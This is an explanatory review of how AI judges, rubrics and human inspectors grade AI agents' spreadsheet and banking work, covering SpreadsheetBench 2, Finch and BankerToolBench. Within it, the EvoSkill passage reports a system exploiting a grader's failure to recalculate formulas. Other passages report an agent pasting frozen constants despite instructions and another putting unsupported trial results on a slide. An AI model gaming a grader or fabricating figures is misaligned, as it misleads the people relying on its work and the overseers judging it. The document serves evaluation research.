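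Agreement rates would be misleading here. When the researchers repeated the grading on 242 of GPT-6 Astra's workbooks, the judge's verdict matched the comparator's 62.4% of the time with the refined rubric and 52.6% with the plain one. The comparator passed only 61 of those workbooks, so a grader that failed every file would have matched it 75% of the time.

For a developer comparing models, the comparator's main drawback is that it gives no credit for partial success. It gave all three models the same result on 225 of the 259 tasks, usually a fail. Both rubrics separated the best model from the worst by at least 12.5 points out of 100 on about 44% of tasks. But a bigger gap isn't necessarily more accurate. On debugging tasks, the plain rubric put GPT-6 Astra 27 and 30 points ahead of the other two models, but it also passed more workbooks overall that contradicted the reference.

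### Why the refined rubric did better

The refined rubric had two advantages over the plain one. Its writer had seen how the reference differed from the original, and the researchers had tested it on an attempt. To separate their effects, Hasanbeig and colleagues also graded GPT-6 Astra's workbooks with the untested first draft of each checklist. They added a fourth version, which they had revised after comparing attempts by all three models. The table shows averages over three rounds of grading. The last column gives the share of workbooks whose verdict changed between rounds.

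| Rubric | Wrong workbooks passed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47.3% | 7.4% |
| Checklist, first draft | 32.7% | 6.2% |
| Checklist revised after one model's attempt (the refined rubric) | 32.1% | 9.1% |
| Checklist revised after three models' attempts | 40.6% | 9.5% |

Testing the first draft on one attempt changed only 30 of the 259 checklists, and the refined rubric did no better than the draft. The improvement over the plain rubric came from the guidance, the reference differences or both, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

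This limits how far the result applies in practice. The writer of the refined rubric had in effect seen the answer key, and the study then scored the rubric by its agreement with that key. A firm grading new work normally has no reference workbook, so its rubric would be closer to the plain one, perhaps with better guidance. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison tests the whole process of building the rubric.

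The plain rubrics, which a model wrote without the key, were nearly five times as long as the refined ones and covered more of the corrections that the comparator checks for (57% against 46%). But they also contradicted 14.0% of the comparator's requirements, against 2.6% for the refined rubrics. A long rubric may therefore mention the right cell but give the wrong number for it.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the plain rubrics, judged every file and produced a third of the files. These overlapping roles probably have little effect on the comparison between the two rubrics, since the judge was the same for both. They could still affect how many wrong workbooks passed, since a judge may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

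### A live link that counted as a mistake

One of the 37 workbooks that failed only on preserved cells models a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company largely with borrowed money. The agent's task was to audit the file thoroughly and fix the listed kinds of fault, including "hardcoded values that should be formulas". Cell C33 on the LBO sheet held a typed rate of 0.053. The agent replaced it with a link to the sheet that lists the company's debts, where a formula calculates the same rate from two parts.

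| Cell | Reference workbook | Submission |
|---|---|---|
| LBO, C33 | 0.053, typed in | Link to H9 on the debt schedule |
| Debt schedule, H9 | =F9+G9 | =F9+G9 |
| Debt schedule, F9 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Debt schedule, G9 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Since 0.018 plus 0.035 is 0.053, C33 has the same value in both workbooks and would have matched in value mode. But this is one of the nine tasks in formula mode, so the comparator checked the text of a link against the number 0.053 and recorded a mismatch.

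The agent's version is more useful because only the link would update if the debt schedule changed later. The agent had made the kind of repair requested, but in a cell that had to stay unchanged to pass the comparison.

All 21 target cells in the submission matched. Of the 4,436 preserved cells, 4,390 (98.96%) matched, which is below the wrapper's 99.8% threshold. The wrapper allows eight mismatches in a file of this size, and there were 46. C33 alone would not have failed the workbook under the wrapper, but it would have under the benchmark's own rule. Hasanbeig and colleagues checked C33, the first mismatch on the comparator's list, directly in the stored files. The other 45 mismatches may be just as harmless, but the example doesn't establish that.

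With the refined rubric, the judge gave the submission full marks, because the most heavily weighted criterion accepts equivalent live links. With the plain rubric, it gave 2.3 out of 4, mainly because it reported that the workbook had no cap on interest deductions and that the agent had left some forecasts unrepaired. The researchers did not verify these faults. If they are real, the comparator failed a faulty workbook for the wrong reason, and the judge missed the real faults when using the refined rubric.

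Formula mode can account for at most 27 of the 37 cases, because it covers nine tasks with three attempts each. At least ten cases therefore come from the other modes. In value mode, a preserved cell counts as a mismatch only if its number has changed by more than the tolerance, and such a change may well be damage the agent caused.

The benchmark's designers wanted every task to have a single correct solution, but one debugging request in *SpreadsheetBench 2* asks the agent to fix hardcoded values, inconsistent formatting, "best practice violations" and anything else that could affect accuracy or maintenance. An agent that took this literally would change cells the reference solution leaves alone. The benchmark's instructions forbid altering filled cells unless the task calls for it, but a request for a thorough audit arguably does. Only four of the 240 debugging workbooks in the RubricCraft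 study passed the comparator. Most of the failures probably reflect errors the agents didn't find, since Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier corrected only half of the target cells in these tasks. The paper concedes that exact matching may give equivalent solutions too little credit.

### Missing results and unstable verdicts

The agents had saved their workbooks without cached values, so the judge's main grades come from copies recalculated in Excel. Hasanbeig and colleagues also had the judge grade GPT-6 Astra's original files three times, which shows how much the missing values affected the grades.

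With the refined rubric, the judge changed its verdict between rounds on 16.5% of the original files and 9.1% of the recalculated copies. It passed between 43% and 52% of the wrong workbooks when it graded the originals, and 32% when it graded the copies. Recalculating the files reduced missed errors about as much as switching from the plain rubric to the refined one, and it takes no expertise. With the plain rubric, recalculation did not make the judge's verdicts more consistent between rounds.

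The judge reported the missing results in good rounds and bad ones, but its verdict depended on whether it then worked out the formulas itself or took old numbers from a list of differences between the original and the submission. In one round of a template task, it mistook the original workbook's gross profit for the agent's result and gave a corrected model 1.6 out of 4. In the other two rounds, it evaluated the formulas and gave the same file full marks.

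Missing results can also make a wrong workbook look right, as in a template task about a bond. The issuer of a bond pays interest, called the coupon, and repays the principal at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol's workbook recorded the entire final payment of $15,900 as coupon. This inflated the gain on extinguishment, the profit a company records when it retires a debt for less than the debt's value in its accounts. The workbook gave a gain of $15,825, while the reference gives $825. The $15,000 difference is presumably the principal.

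Using the refined rubric, the judge gave the original file 4 out of 4 after reading the formulas and concluding that they separated the principal from the interest. It gave the recalculated copy 2.7 with the same rubric and identified both the misrecorded payment and the inflated gain. The gain was easy to notice in the recalculated copy because it was nearly as large as the final payment, but the original file showed no figure for it.

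The comparator has a similar problem. *EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) reports that the benchmark's evaluation script compares cached values without recalculating formulas. The paper describes a system in which one agent studies another's attempts and writes instructions to raise the other's score. An earlier version of the system found this gap and exploited it by instructing the other agent to repair the text of formulas but never recalculate them. In an office, those instructions would produce workbooks with missing or outdated results.

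The current system's grader recalculates every formula in LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel. If LibreOffice can't calculate a formula that the agent left unchanged, the grader uses the result stored in the original workbook. That result may be out of date if the agent changed a cell that the formula depends on. *SheetAlign* avoids this problem by recalculating in Excel before the final comparison.

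### Errors in the reference workbooks

*SpreadsheetBench 2* employed 20 finance professionals, who spent more than 1,500 hours on the tasks. Two reviewers attempted each task without seeing the reference workbook, then inspected the original and reference workbooks for unintended defects. The reviewers rejected about 80 of some 400 candidate tasks, and the designers repaired 96 of the remaining 321.

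Some tasks still had faults. Huang and colleagues could use only 218 of the 297 tasks that the comparator grades. They dropped some because the saved values in the reference workbook differed from the results of a fresh recalculation. An agent that completed such a task correctly and then recalculated its file would fail.

Hasanbeig and colleagues also found errors of judgment when they revised checklists against the attempts of all three models. The comparison led them to change 29 checklists, 20 of which had seemed sound when tested on a single attempt. AI agents reviewed 19 of those 20 changes in the audit that found the reference wrong on 11 of 19 tasks. They examined the cells where the models' workbooks differed from the reference, and judged that 11 changes improved the checklist, four made it worse and four made no difference.

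If the agents were right, at least 4% of the 259 tasks have a faulty reference. The true share could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 240 tasks, or lower, because no finance professional confirmed the findings. AI reviewers may prefer the same textbook conventions as the models whose work they review. Where the reference follows a less common convention, as it arguably does with Procter & Gamble's debt, the reviewers could mistake a different definition for an error.

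Agreement among models is weak evidence for the same reason. Two of the three models come from OpenAI, and all three may have learned similar habits. The audit found that some of the revised checklists were worse because they accepted a mistake that all three models had made. This helps explain why, on the audited tasks, the checklists revised after three models' attempts passed 61% of the GPT-6 Astra workbooks that the comparator's cell counts marked as wrong, while the first drafts passed 11%. Presumably some of those workbooks were correct and others were wrong, but only an expert who examined the files could tell how many of each there were.

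Faulty references probably explain few of the errors that the refined rubric missed in the main experiment. The checklists for the audited tasks had not changed after testing on a single attempt, so the refined rubric's rate on those tasks is also 11%, well below its overall rate of about 30%. The rubric's writer had worked from the reference, so the rubric tended to repeat the reference's mistakes and fail the same workbooks as the comparator. Both graders could therefore fail a correct workbook if its reference was faulty.

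Many tasks also share a reference. According to Huang and colleagues, each debugging project has ten tasks based on one reference workbook, and each financial-modelling project has five. The 100 debugging tasks therefore rest on roughly ten workbooks. One mistake in a workbook could affect several tasks, so the 11 faulty tasks may come from fewer than 11 faulty workbooks. The study's published margins of error are also too narrow because they treat every task as independent. This includes the range of 6.7 to 19.5 percentage points for the gap between the two rubrics on wrong workbooks.

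## What people miss when they inspect a workbook

Most evaluations treat people's verdicts as the standard and test other graders against them, which works only if people notice most of the faults in a file. In *FINCH*, a test of AI agents on finance and accounting work, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came across faults that their AI judge had caught and their human graders had missed. They didn't count these faults, but since the early 1990s other researchers have measured how well people find spreadsheet errors. In most of those experiments, people found between half and three quarters of the errors, even though they knew to look for them.

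### Two graders for the same finance work

Finch consists of 172 jobs, many of them reconstructed from the emails and spreadsheets of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. A typical job combines several tasks, such as importing data, calculating results and drawing a chart. The median job covers about 15,000 cells and 212 formulas, and the largest covers 3.7 million cells.

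Of the five annotators, two had a background in both finance and computer science and three in computer science alone. To grade a job, they opened the original files, the reference and the agent's output in adjacent tabs. They passed the output if it did what the request asked without critical errors, omissions or unintended changes, even if it did not match the reference exactly.

The AI judge, GPT-5-mini, doesn't open the files. A program turns them into text and screenshots, and the selection depends on the kind of task:

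- When the agent had to edit a file, the judge receives two lists of differences, one between the original and the reference and one between the original and the agent's version. It also gets screenshots of the changed sheets and an extract from the original. For each changed sheet, the extract contains the first and last ten rows, the first five columns, and any other row or column with an edited cell.
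- When the agent had to create a workbook, the judge receives every value and formula in the reference and in the agent's file, plus screenshots of all the sheets.
- When the agent had to answer a question, the judge receives the reference answer and the agent's answer, sometimes with the source files.

The judge considers whether the work is complete, whether the numbers and formulas are correct, whether the agent made unnecessary changes and whether the result is readable. It then passes or fails the job and gives a short reason.

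| | GPT 5.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs the annotators passed | 66 (38.4%) | 43 (25.0%) |
| Jobs the judge passed | 72 (41.9%) | 50 (29.1%) |
| Jobs with the same verdict from both | 82.1% | 90.2% |
| Share of the annotators' passes that the judge also passed | 83.3% | 88.4% |
| Share of the judge's passes that the annotators also passed | 73.6% | 76.0% |

For Claude, these figures mean that the judge and the annotators both passed 38 jobs, the judge alone passed 12 and the annotators alone passed five. The percentages for GPT 5.1 Pro don't quite match its pass counts, but they imply about 30 disagreements, including 11 to 13 jobs that only the annotators passed.

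The agreement is higher than low pass rates alone would produce. A judge that failed everything would have agreed with the annotators on 75% of Claude's jobs and 62% of GPT's. Cohen's kappa is about 0.75 for Claude and 0.63 for GPT, which researchers usually call substantial agreement.

### Formulas that turned into constants

Dong and colleagues concluded that the judge was right and the annotators were wrong in some of the disagreements. Their example is an agent that silently replaces formulas with fixed values, which they say is hard to detect by looking at the spreadsheet on screen. This is plausible because the reference and the agent's file would show the same numbers in adjacent tabs, as with the pasted totals in the invented sales workbook. An annotator would have to click on the right cell to discover that a formula is missing, while the judge reads the formulas as text. A person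 given the same list of differences as the judge could presumably spot the fault just as easily.

Dong and colleagues don't report how many times this happened. It could only have happened on jobs that the annotators passed and the judge failed, so there were at most five cases for Claude and about 13 for GPT. Some of those disagreements had other causes. The judge was sometimes too literal, and the software that prepared its material couldn't read certain files.

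Dong and colleagues also list "benign formula-to-constant conversions" among the changes the judge penalised too harshly. Whether the judge is right to penalise such a change depends on whether anyone will update the figures. Replacing a formula with a constant is harmless in a table of last year's results, but it is a serious fault in a forecast that somebody will rerun with new figures.

A fault that both the judge and the annotators overlooked would not show up as a disagreement. To count such faults, a researcher has to know in advance where they are.

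### Searching for known errors

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 undergraduates search a spreadsheet in which he had planted eight errors. They first worked alone, then inspected it again in 20 groups of three, and Panko took steps to stop them from rushing. Individuals found 63% of the errors on average and were overconfident. Groups found 83%, but only by pooling what their members had already found. No group found a new error, and one lost an error that a member had spotted earlier.

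Accountants have done no better on simpler material. In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (1993), 30 certified public accountants and 30 business-school students searched six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. They found about 55% of the errors, although these were simple and conspicuous.

Later researchers varied the conditions. *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996) compared people who could see the formulas with people who saw only the results. Howe and Simkin tested a large group of students in 2006. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) adapted the same spreadsheet to compare students with professionals, most of them accountants.

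Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) therefore used spreadsheets containing mistakes that students had made by accident. It also reports a thesis by Warren Anderson, whose participants averaged nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience.

| Experiment | Inspectors | Errors | Share found |
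|---|---|---|---|
| Galletta and colleagues | 113 business-school students | 8 | About 50% |
| Anderson, 2004 | 65 experienced users | 15 | 37% |
| Howe and Simkin, 2006 | 228 students | 43 | 67% |
| Bishop and McDaid | 13 professionals | 42 | 72% |
| Bishop and McDaid | 34 accounting and finance students | 42 | 58% |
| Aurigemma and Panko | Undergraduates | 97 accidental errors in 44 spreadsheets | 56% |

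The result for accidental errors is close to the rest, so planting errors doesn't seem to distort the overall rate much. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews nine experiments with over 1,000 participants and puts the average rate at 60%.

Bishop and McDaid counted only errors that people corrected, which understates how many they noticed. One formula pointed to the wrong cell on another sheet and multiplied a figure by four when it was already a yearly total. 38% of the professionals repaired it. Another 46% noticed a problem but corrected it wrongly, usually by fixing the reference and leaving the multiplication.

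### Why some errors escape nearly everyone

The averages hide large differences between types of error. In Anderson's experiment, 58% of the inspectors noticed that a formula omitted a variable, but only 15% noticed a number stored as text, which Excel may leave out of a total. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports that detection approaches 90% only for typing and pointing slips in short formulas, and that people do much worse on faulty logic, long formulas and missing items. *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection* (Teo and Lee-Partridge, 2001) likewise found that detection depends on practice and on the type and prominence of the error.

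People also tend to look in the same places. Bishop and McDaid recorded which cells their participants selected, and those who inspected more cells corrected more errors. *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008), a second paper on the experiment, reports that when a row or column repeated the same formula, both students and professionals checked the first few cells, but far fewer of them looked at the rest.

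That habit makes a hardcoded value easy to miss. One row in their spreadsheet projects payroll costs for five years, with formulas in the first four cells and a typed 235600 in the last. Somebody who checks the first two cells and assumes the rest follow the pattern would miss it. Bishop and McDaid give no separate detection rate for this cell. Such values are also common in real workbooks. Panko cites a survey of an Australian mining company that found numbers typed over formulas in about 30% of its spreadsheets.

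Displaying the formulas may not help much. In the experiment by Galletta and colleagues, people who could refer to the formulas found no more errors than people who saw only the results. This complicates Finch's explanation, because it suggests that people may not check a formula even when they can see it. Even so, people need to see a cell's contents to find a pasted constant that equals the correct result.

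Instructions seem to matter more. Howe and Simkin told their students that the spreadsheet might contain spelling and other clerical errors, and the students found 66% of them. In Bishop and McDaid's version, students corrected 11% of such errors and professionals 17%. The participants showed little interest in these errors, and most of the professionals considered them irrelevant. A grader who has been told to check for hardcoded values may therefore find many more of them than one who has been asked which file is better.

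Experience helps with some errors. The professionals corrected 79% of the formula errors and the students 63%. But one formula checked expenses against a limit of 7,000 instead of the 70,000 given in the sheet's instructions. Only 38% of the professionals fixed it, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula at a glance and so didn't read it closely.

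These experiments used small spreadsheets, mostly with students, so the rates don't transfer directly to professional graders. Professionals who grade an agent's work know the subject, may spend an hour or more on a file, and in Finch had a reference to compare it with. But their workbooks are far larger, and nobody has told them that the files contain errors. Software teams limit an inspection session to about 100 lines of code because people find fewer errors in longer sessions, whereas the average Finch job contains 21,500 formulas. People who aren't asked to look for errors may hardly check at all. In a user study of *TableTalk* (2025), an AI assistant for building spreadsheets, participants did little testing of the formulas it wrote, and evaluators later found errors in them.

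### Agreeing because both missed the fault

Panko's group results suggest that people tend to overlook the same errors. If each student had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, all three members of a group would miss it only 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). The groups would then have found 95% of the errors, but they found 83%.

Bishop and McDaid ruled out poor teamwork as a partial explanation for that gap by pooling the individual results of every possible trio of students, without any meetings. The trios would have corrected 81% of the errors on average, against 93% if the students' misses had been independent. They would fall short because some errors are hard for nearly everyone. Additional inspectors are still worth having. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) notes that the gains in Panko's groups came mainly from the errors that individuals found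 hardest.

Shared misses can make agreement look like accuracy. Suppose a workbook contains one error, and a grader fails it only after finding that error. If a share *p* of graders would find it, then two graders picked at random give the same verdict with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

The first term is the chance that both find the error, and the second is the chance that both miss it. The table applies this formula to four of Anderson's planted errors.

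| Planted error | Inspectors who found it | Both find it | Both miss it | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula covers an incomplete range | 52% | 27% | 23% | 50% |
| Mistyped number in the data | 32% | 10% | 46% | 56% |
| Formula sums values it should not | 17% | 3% | 69% | 72% |
| Date fault linked to the year 2000 | 2% | 0% | 96% | 96% |

Two inspectors would agree most often on the error that almost nobody found. Averaged over Anderson's 15 errors, they would agree 62% of the time, and in about 70% of those cases both would have missed the error.

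Correcting agreement for chance doesn't solve the problem. Two people might grade 100 workbooks, of which 40 are sound, 40 have obvious faults and 20 contain pasted constants that neither notices. If they agree on all 100, their kappa is 1, yet a third of the workbooks they pass are faulty.

Two experts can also overlook the same fault in a pairwise comparison. The 70.8% agreement between GDPval's experts may include such cases, but the rate can't show how many.

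Faults that people all miss also count against a judge that catches them. When Finch's judge correctly failed a workbook that the annotators had passed, its agreement rate went down. A developer who adjusts a judge until it matches people's verdicts may teach it to pass the faults that people overlook. Researchers can avoid this by planting known errors and scoring each grader against those errors, as Yen and colleagues did with a model judge.

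### What professionals notice that a formula scan does not

A program can easily list every forecast cell that contains a typed number instead of a formula. But it would pass a workbook in which all the formulas work and the method is wrong, such as one that values a bank as if it were a manufacturer. Someone who knows the business may notice that mistake within minutes.

Aurigemma and Panko's results support this case for human graders. Most of the 97 accidental errors were planning mistakes, in which the workbook's author had the wrong idea before typing anything. People found 48% of those and 69% of the errors in which the author had the right idea but typed it incorrectly. Aurigemma and Panko also tested Excel's built-in error check and the commercial program Spreadsheet Professional. Five people who already knew the errors' locations recorded whether each program had flagged them usefully.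 They recorded five useful flags out of 970 opportunities.

Checking programs have done much better elsewhere. The tools in Anderson's study caught the number stored as text 82% of the time, compared with 15% for people. Powell, Baker and Lawson examined 50 spreadsheets that companies were using, running software first and then reading the remaining formulas. Reading turned up only 17.8% of the errors they found. But they spent just over three hours on each spreadsheet and didn't discuss its purpose with its author, so they may have missed many wrong methods. These programs all predate language models. An AI judge that reads the formulas and the request can question a method too, though it may do so badly.

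The professional's contribution may matter more when an AI agent builds the workbook. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 24 AI agents build complete company valuation models. Every agent scored higher on mechanical construction than on financial judgment. The median gap was 26 points out of 100, compared with a gap of 3.6 points for senior analysts doing the same tasks. An agent's model is therefore more likely to be wrong in its assumptions about the company than in its arithmetic.

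But professionals also disagree about assumptions without any of them being wrong. Lu and colleagues took models that different analysts had built for the same company and graded one as if another were the answer key. In the median comparison, only a third of the figures fell within the usual tolerances. The risk-free interest rate, which analysts can largely read off the market, matched in 66% of comparisons. The overall discount rate, which depends on several judgments about the company, matched in 13%.

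A low agreement rate can therefore come from reasonable differences of opinion, and a high one from reviewers missing the same errors. GAUGE, a benchmark by Lu and colleagues, handles these two problems separately. It uses code to check whether the balance sheet balances and whether the forecasts contain formulas, and it caps the score of any workbook with hardcoded forecasts, however good the rest is. For the discount rate, it accepts a range of values based on what professionals have used in practice.

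## Long rubrics and a judge that opens the files in BankerToolBench

People who inspect a workbook without a checklist tend to look in the same places and miss the same faults. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 100 investment-banking tasks, each with a checklist written by bankers. These rubrics average 150 criteria, and the team built an AI judge called Gandalf that opens the agent's files to apply them. A typical task is to build a valuation model or a pitch deck from a folder of documents and market data. Most tasks (86%) call for an Excel workbook, and 36% call for Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files together.

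### How bankers wrote the rubrics

One banker wrote the request, did the work, compared the result with an AI agent's attempt and drafted the rubric. A second banker reviewed everything and sent it back until both were satisfied. Two more bankers then had to accept it.

The rubrics grew long because different bankers pointed out very different flaws in the same file when committees graded without a rubric early in the project. The bankers struggled to agree on criteria when they wrote them from scratch, and rubrics for similar tasks varied haphazardly. Lau and colleagues then gave the writers draft criteria from a language model, target weights for each category and templates with blanks for the key values. The templates made the rubrics more consistent, but a fault in a template could recur in every task of that type.

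Every rubric has criteria in six categories.

| Category | What the criteria cover |
|---|---|
| Technical correctness | Method, working formulas, key figures |
| Client readiness and presentation | Layout, naming, colour coding |
| Instruction following | Required files, assumptions and formats |
| Transparency and auditability | Sources and disclosed assumptions |
| Internal consistency | Names and numbers that match across sheets, slides and files |
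| Risk and compliance | Risks, caveats and legal disclaimers |

Each criterion is pass or fail and has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). Bankers reviewed every critical criterion to confirm that failing it would make a deliverable unacceptable to share with a client.

### How a high score can hide a fatal flaw

The score is the weight of the criteria passed as a percentage of the total weight:

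score = 100 × (weight of passed criteria ÷ weight of all criteria)

Suppose a workbook meets every criterion in an invented rubric except a critical one, that the balance sheet must balance.

| Weight | Criteria | Passed | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (critical) | 20 | 19 | 200 | 190 |
| 5 (major) | 50 | 50 | 250 | 250 |
| 3 (minor) | 50 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| 1 (nice to have) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
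| Total | 150 | 149 | 630 | 620 |

The workbook scores 98.4, although no banker could send it to a client. A second workbook that balances but fails 40 minor criteria loses 120 points and scores 81.0, so it ranks below the unusable one. GAUGE caps the scores of workbooks with hardcoded forecasts, but BankerToolBench's formula has no such cap. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that a deliverable scoring above 95 may still be unfit for a client.

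### How Gandalf grades a file

Gandalf is itself an agent. The steps below combine its original description with the later version in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, Handshake AI.

1. Gandalf starts after the working agent has finished. It runs in the same environment, with the same software and the same tools for looking up market data and company filings. It works on a temporary copy, so it cannot alter what it grades.
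2. It receives the request, the agent's final message, the criteria without their weights, and a page of guidance on banking conventions that applies to every task.
3. For each criterion, it decides which files to open and what to check. It can read formulas, run code or look up a source.
4. It returns a pass or fail with its reasoning and evidence.
5. A program combines the verdicts with the weights to calculate the score.

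In one task, an agent modelled a merger between the defence companies Raytheon and General Dynamics. Gandalf found that the model put Raytheon's assets at $162,861 million but its liabilities and equity at $161,059 million. It looked up the accounts and traced the $1,802 million gap to minority interest (outside investors' share of subsidiaries), which the agent had left out. When checking a valuation of Uber, Gandalf ran a script that found no formulas in the workbook.

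The Uber rubric also shows how a criterion can be too strict. A critical criterion requires the company's total value to be within 5% of $84.5 billion, and the agent's model gave $174.7 billion. But the request gives a discount rate and a valuation multiple but no growth rates. The banker's model has revenue growing 7% a year, while the agent's has it growing about 12.5% in the first year, after 18% the year before. Unless the attached files established which growth rates to use, the agent failed for making a different forecast, the problem Lu and colleagues found when they graded one analyst's model against another's.

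### A merger model of frozen numbers

A merger model calculates whether buying a company would raise or lower the buyer's earnings per share. Lau and colleagues describe an agent that had to build one for the software company Datadog buying its rival PagerDuty, paying with cash, shares or half of each. The agent had instructions for writing and recalculating Excel formulas, and it defined a function for writing them but never used it. Instead, it did the calculations in Python and pasted the results into the workbook as constants.

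In an invented example of why that matters, a buyer earns $200 million on 400 million shares, or $0.500 per share. The target adds $14 million of earnings, and the buyer pays with new shares.

| | Original price | Price 50% higher |
|---|---|---|
| New shares | 20 million | 30 million |
| Combined earnings | $214 million | $214 million |
| Earnings per share, live formula | $0.510 | $0.498 |
| Earnings per share, pasted constant | $0.510 | $0.510 |

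The deal lowers earnings per share at the higher price, but the frozen workbook still shows an increase. Bankers build these models to try out different prices, so Lau and colleagues call the agent's version, which scored 22 out of 100, unusable.

### Invented trial results

Another agent had to make a slide comparing drugs, with footnotes citing the clinical trials and their sources. One of the drugs was eblasakimab, from ASLAN Pharmaceuticals. The agent noted that it needed a more reliable source than its own memory, then searched for the company's filings and found none. It still put specific trial results for the drug on the slide.

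Recalculation can't expose this fault, because nothing on the slide is calculated. The slide also looks finished, which it wouldn't if the agent had left the cells blank. A grader has to look for the source of the numbers. Gandalf has the same filings tool, so it could find that the environment holds no filings from the company. That would show that the numbers had no support there, but not what the real results were. The agent's log gives more evidence, because it records both the remark and the empty search. Lau and colleagues found the case by having a language model analyse such logs, and they don't give Gandalf's verdict on the slide.

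### Judges that read extracted text

Some judges never open the original files. Archipelago, the judge for the APEX-Agents benchmark, extracts the contents of the changed files and gives them to a model to grade. Lau and colleagues argue that it is "fundamentally incapable" of checking some criteria, because its extraction reduces formulas to their values. But extraction can preserve formulas, as Finch's software does by keeping them as text.

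The follow-up by Dücker and colleagues tested the judges on 24 BankerToolBench tasks with 2,464 criteria. Two bankers graded each criterion, and a senior reviewer settled the verdicts. The table gives the share of criteria that each judge got wrong when running on Gemini 3 Flash. AutoRubric reads the log of the agent's actions but has no access to the finished files.

| Type of check | Gandalf | Archipelago | AutoRubric |
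|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a stated figure | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| Recalculating a figure | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% |
| Accounting rules, such as signs | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Tracing a value between sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| All criteria | 9.2% | 10.3% | 11.1% |

The differences are smaller than the original argument suggests. Many criteria state the expected number, so a judge can check them from extracted text. The log also gives AutoRubric a lot of information, because it includes the code that built the workbook. A judge reading the Datadog agent's script, for example, could see that it wrote constants. Access to formulas should help most in tracing a value from one sheet to another, yet Gandalf did slightly worse there than the other two. The study has no separate category for formulas versus hardcoded values, so Archipelago may still fail on the criteria that Lau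 and colleagues had in mind.

The gap between Gandalf and Archipelago depends on the model used as the judge. Dücker and colleagues compare judges by their F1 score on failed criteria, which combines the share of real failures a judge catches with the share of its fail verdicts that are right. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf scored 0.864 and Archipelago 0.852, a difference that could be due to chance. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf scored 0.892 and Archipelago 0.765. Archipelago raised about 238 more false alarms with GPT-5.4 than with Gemini, perhaps because a stricter model fails a criterion when it can't find the evidence in the extracted text.

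Dücker and colleagues also switched off Gandalf's banking guidance and its lookup tools. Neither change had a measurable effect on F1, although the guidance made Gandalf slightly more likely to mark a criterion as failed. The tools may have added little because the agent had often already saved the market data and filings it used to the folder Gandalf inspects.

### Checking Gandalf against bankers

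Lau and colleagues first tested Gandalf on 13 tasks with 1,356 criteria. Two experienced bankers graded every criterion separately, and a third person resolved their disagreements.

| Pair | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Banker 1 and banker 2 | 84.6% | 0.69 |
| Banker 1 and the consensus | 90.9% | 0.82 |
| Banker 2 and the consensus | 85.8% | 0.72 |
| Gandalf and the consensus | 88.2% | 0.76 |

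The paper gives the kappa "between humans" as 0.69 to 0.82, but only the lower figure compares the two bankers with each other.

Gandalf's 88.2% is higher than the bankers' 84.6%, but the two figures don show which grades better, because they measure different kinds of agreement. A mistake by either of two bankers usually makes them disagree with each other, while only the judge's mistakes lower its agreement with a reliable consensus. If two bankers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of criteria (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). A judge that is right 88% of the time matches the correct answers more often than these bankers match each other, even though it makes more mistakes than either of them.

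Comparing Gandalf and the two bankers with the consensus is fairer, and on that measure Gandalf falls between the bankers. This comparison still favours the bankers somewhat, because their own verdicts helped form the consensus. Comparing Gandalf directly with each banker would avoid the problem, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

The same figures suggest that the bankers shared some mistakes. They disagreed on 15.4% of the pass-or-fail criteria, and in each case exactly one of them matched the consensus. If the third person had only settled disagreements, the two bankers' rates of departure from the consensus would add up to 15.4%, but they add up to 23.3%. The extra 7.9 points count each criterion where both bankers departed from the consensus twice, so the third person must have overruled both of them on about 4% of the criteria.

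Gandalf's mistakes were mostly missed errors. It passed 18.6% of the criteria that the consensus failed and failed 6.7% of those that the consensus passed. That is roughly 107 missed errors and 52 false alarms, which would raise the average share of criteria passed by about four percentage points. Excluding risk and compliance, which had only 11 criteria, it did best on technical correctness, where it passed 13.2% of the criteria that the consensus failed. The figure for instruction following was 39.6%, or about 27 of 69.

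In the follow-up's larger test, the two bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria and Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash matched the final verdicts on 90.8%, which reversed the headline comparison. Handshake had revised the benchmark's rubrics by then, and clearer criteria might explain why the bankers agreed more. All the files in this test came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5, so the error rates may differ for files from stronger agents.

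Changing Gandalf's underlying model affects which mistakes it makes, as these rates calculated from the study's counts show.

| Model running Gandalf | Missed errors, as share of failed criteria | False alarms, as share of met criteria | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 6.8% | 0.864 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 0.892 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.7% | 16.3% | 0.849 |

GPT-6.1 Sol has the lowest F1 of the three but misses the fewest errors, so a bank that worries most about missed errors might still prefer it.

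### Scores beside bankers' own opinions

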